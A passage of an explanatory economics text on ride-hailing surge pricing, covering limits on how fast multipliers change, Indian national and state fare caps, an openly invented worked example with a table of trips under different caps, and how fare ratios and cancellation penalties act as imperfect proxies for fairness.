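The main drawback of limiting how fast prices can change is that it delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a crowd leaves a stadium and the right multiplier jumps from 1 to 2 for 40 minutes. If the multiplier can rise by only 0.1 every five minutes, it reaches 1.8 just as the last of the crowd goes home. Until then, fares are too low to bring enough cars. If the same limit applies to decreases, fares then stay above normal for another 40 minutes, even though the shortage is over. Limiting only increases would let fares fall immediately,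 but they would still rise too slowly.

If a rule limits the size of each price change, that size becomes a proxy for fair pricing. A platform can comply by keeping fares high all the time, so it never needs to raise them quickly.

### Legal caps on surge

Several governments limit surge pricing by law. In 2025, India's road transport ministry published guidelines that raised the maximum fare from 1.5 times to twice the base fare. India Today NE's *Cab fares can now double during peak hours under new govt rules* explains that state governments set the base fare and that platforms must charge at least half of it. Gandhi reports in *Govt permits surge fares of up to 2x base rate* that the ministry gave the states three months to adopt the guidelines.

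Not all states have followed the higher limit. Uttar Pradesh introduced rules in May 2026 that cap fares at 50 per cent above the base, according to Zee News' *ऐप से कैब बुक की तो किराये की मनमानी नहीं चलेगी!*. Draft rules issued in Maharashtra in 2025 had the same cap and limited discounts to 25 per cent below the official rate, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms*.

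An invented example shows what these limits might do during a large shortage. At the base fare, 200 people want a ride and 80 cars are available. Raising the fare by 1 per cent reduces requests by 0.55 per cent, the figure Cohen and colleagues measured for Uber, and increases the number of cars by 0.5 per cent.

| | No cap | Cap of 2 | Cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2.39 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
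| Requests | 124 | 137 | 160 |
| Cars, and so trips | 124 | 113 | 98 |
| Requests that fail | 0 | 24 | 62 |

Riders who get a car pay less under a cap, but there are fewer cars. A cap of 1.5 reduces the number of trips by 26, and the real loss could be larger because the example leaves out the long pickups of a wild goose chase. If higher fares attracted no extra cars, all three columns would have 80 trips and a cap would not reduce trips at all. A cap is therefore easiest to defend when higher fares can't bring cars in time, or when willingness to pay is a poor guide to need, as in the Sydney siege. A platform that sets driver pay separately could also limit the loss by paying drivers more than the capped fare would normally allow, at its own expense.

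The evidence on actual caps is much weaker than the theory. Castillo lists Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore among the places that have banned or capped surge, and notes that Didi voluntarily replaced it with a queue for riders. The Houston results suggest that riders lose if a platform can't vary its multiplier at all, but a cap of 2 would leave most of the variation in place. The reports on India's rules give no figures for trips, waits or driver pay before and after a cap.

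The Indian rules use the ratio of the fare to the official base fare as a proxy for fairness to riders. Its usefulness depends on how often the states update the base fare. If fuel prices rise and the base fare does not, a fare of twice the base may cover only drivers' costs. A platform can also stay within the limit while charging 1.5 times the base fare all day, and riders in quiet hours would then pay more than under uncapped surge pricing.

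When a cap keeps the fare below what a driver would accept for a trip, the driver can refuse or cancel it. Maharashtra introduced its 2026 rules after many complaints about cancellations and arbitrary demands for money, according to Outlook Business' *What Changes for Ola, Uber, Rapido Under Maharashtra's New Ride-Hailing Rules*. The article does not show that capped fares caused the cancellations. Under the rules, a driver who cancels after accepting a trip must pay 10 per cent of the fare, up to 100 rupees, or 50 per cent at airports, railway stations and hospitals. This penalty creates another proxy, because a driver can avoid it by never accepting an unattractive trip. Cancellations could then fall while just as many people fail to get a ride.

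A better measure would be the share of people opening the app for a ride who get one, along with how long they wait and what they pay. Because Indian states are adopting different limits at different times, researchers could compare these figures across states, much as Hall, Horton and Knoepfle compared American cities. The researchers would need the platforms' records of app openings and several months of data after each change.
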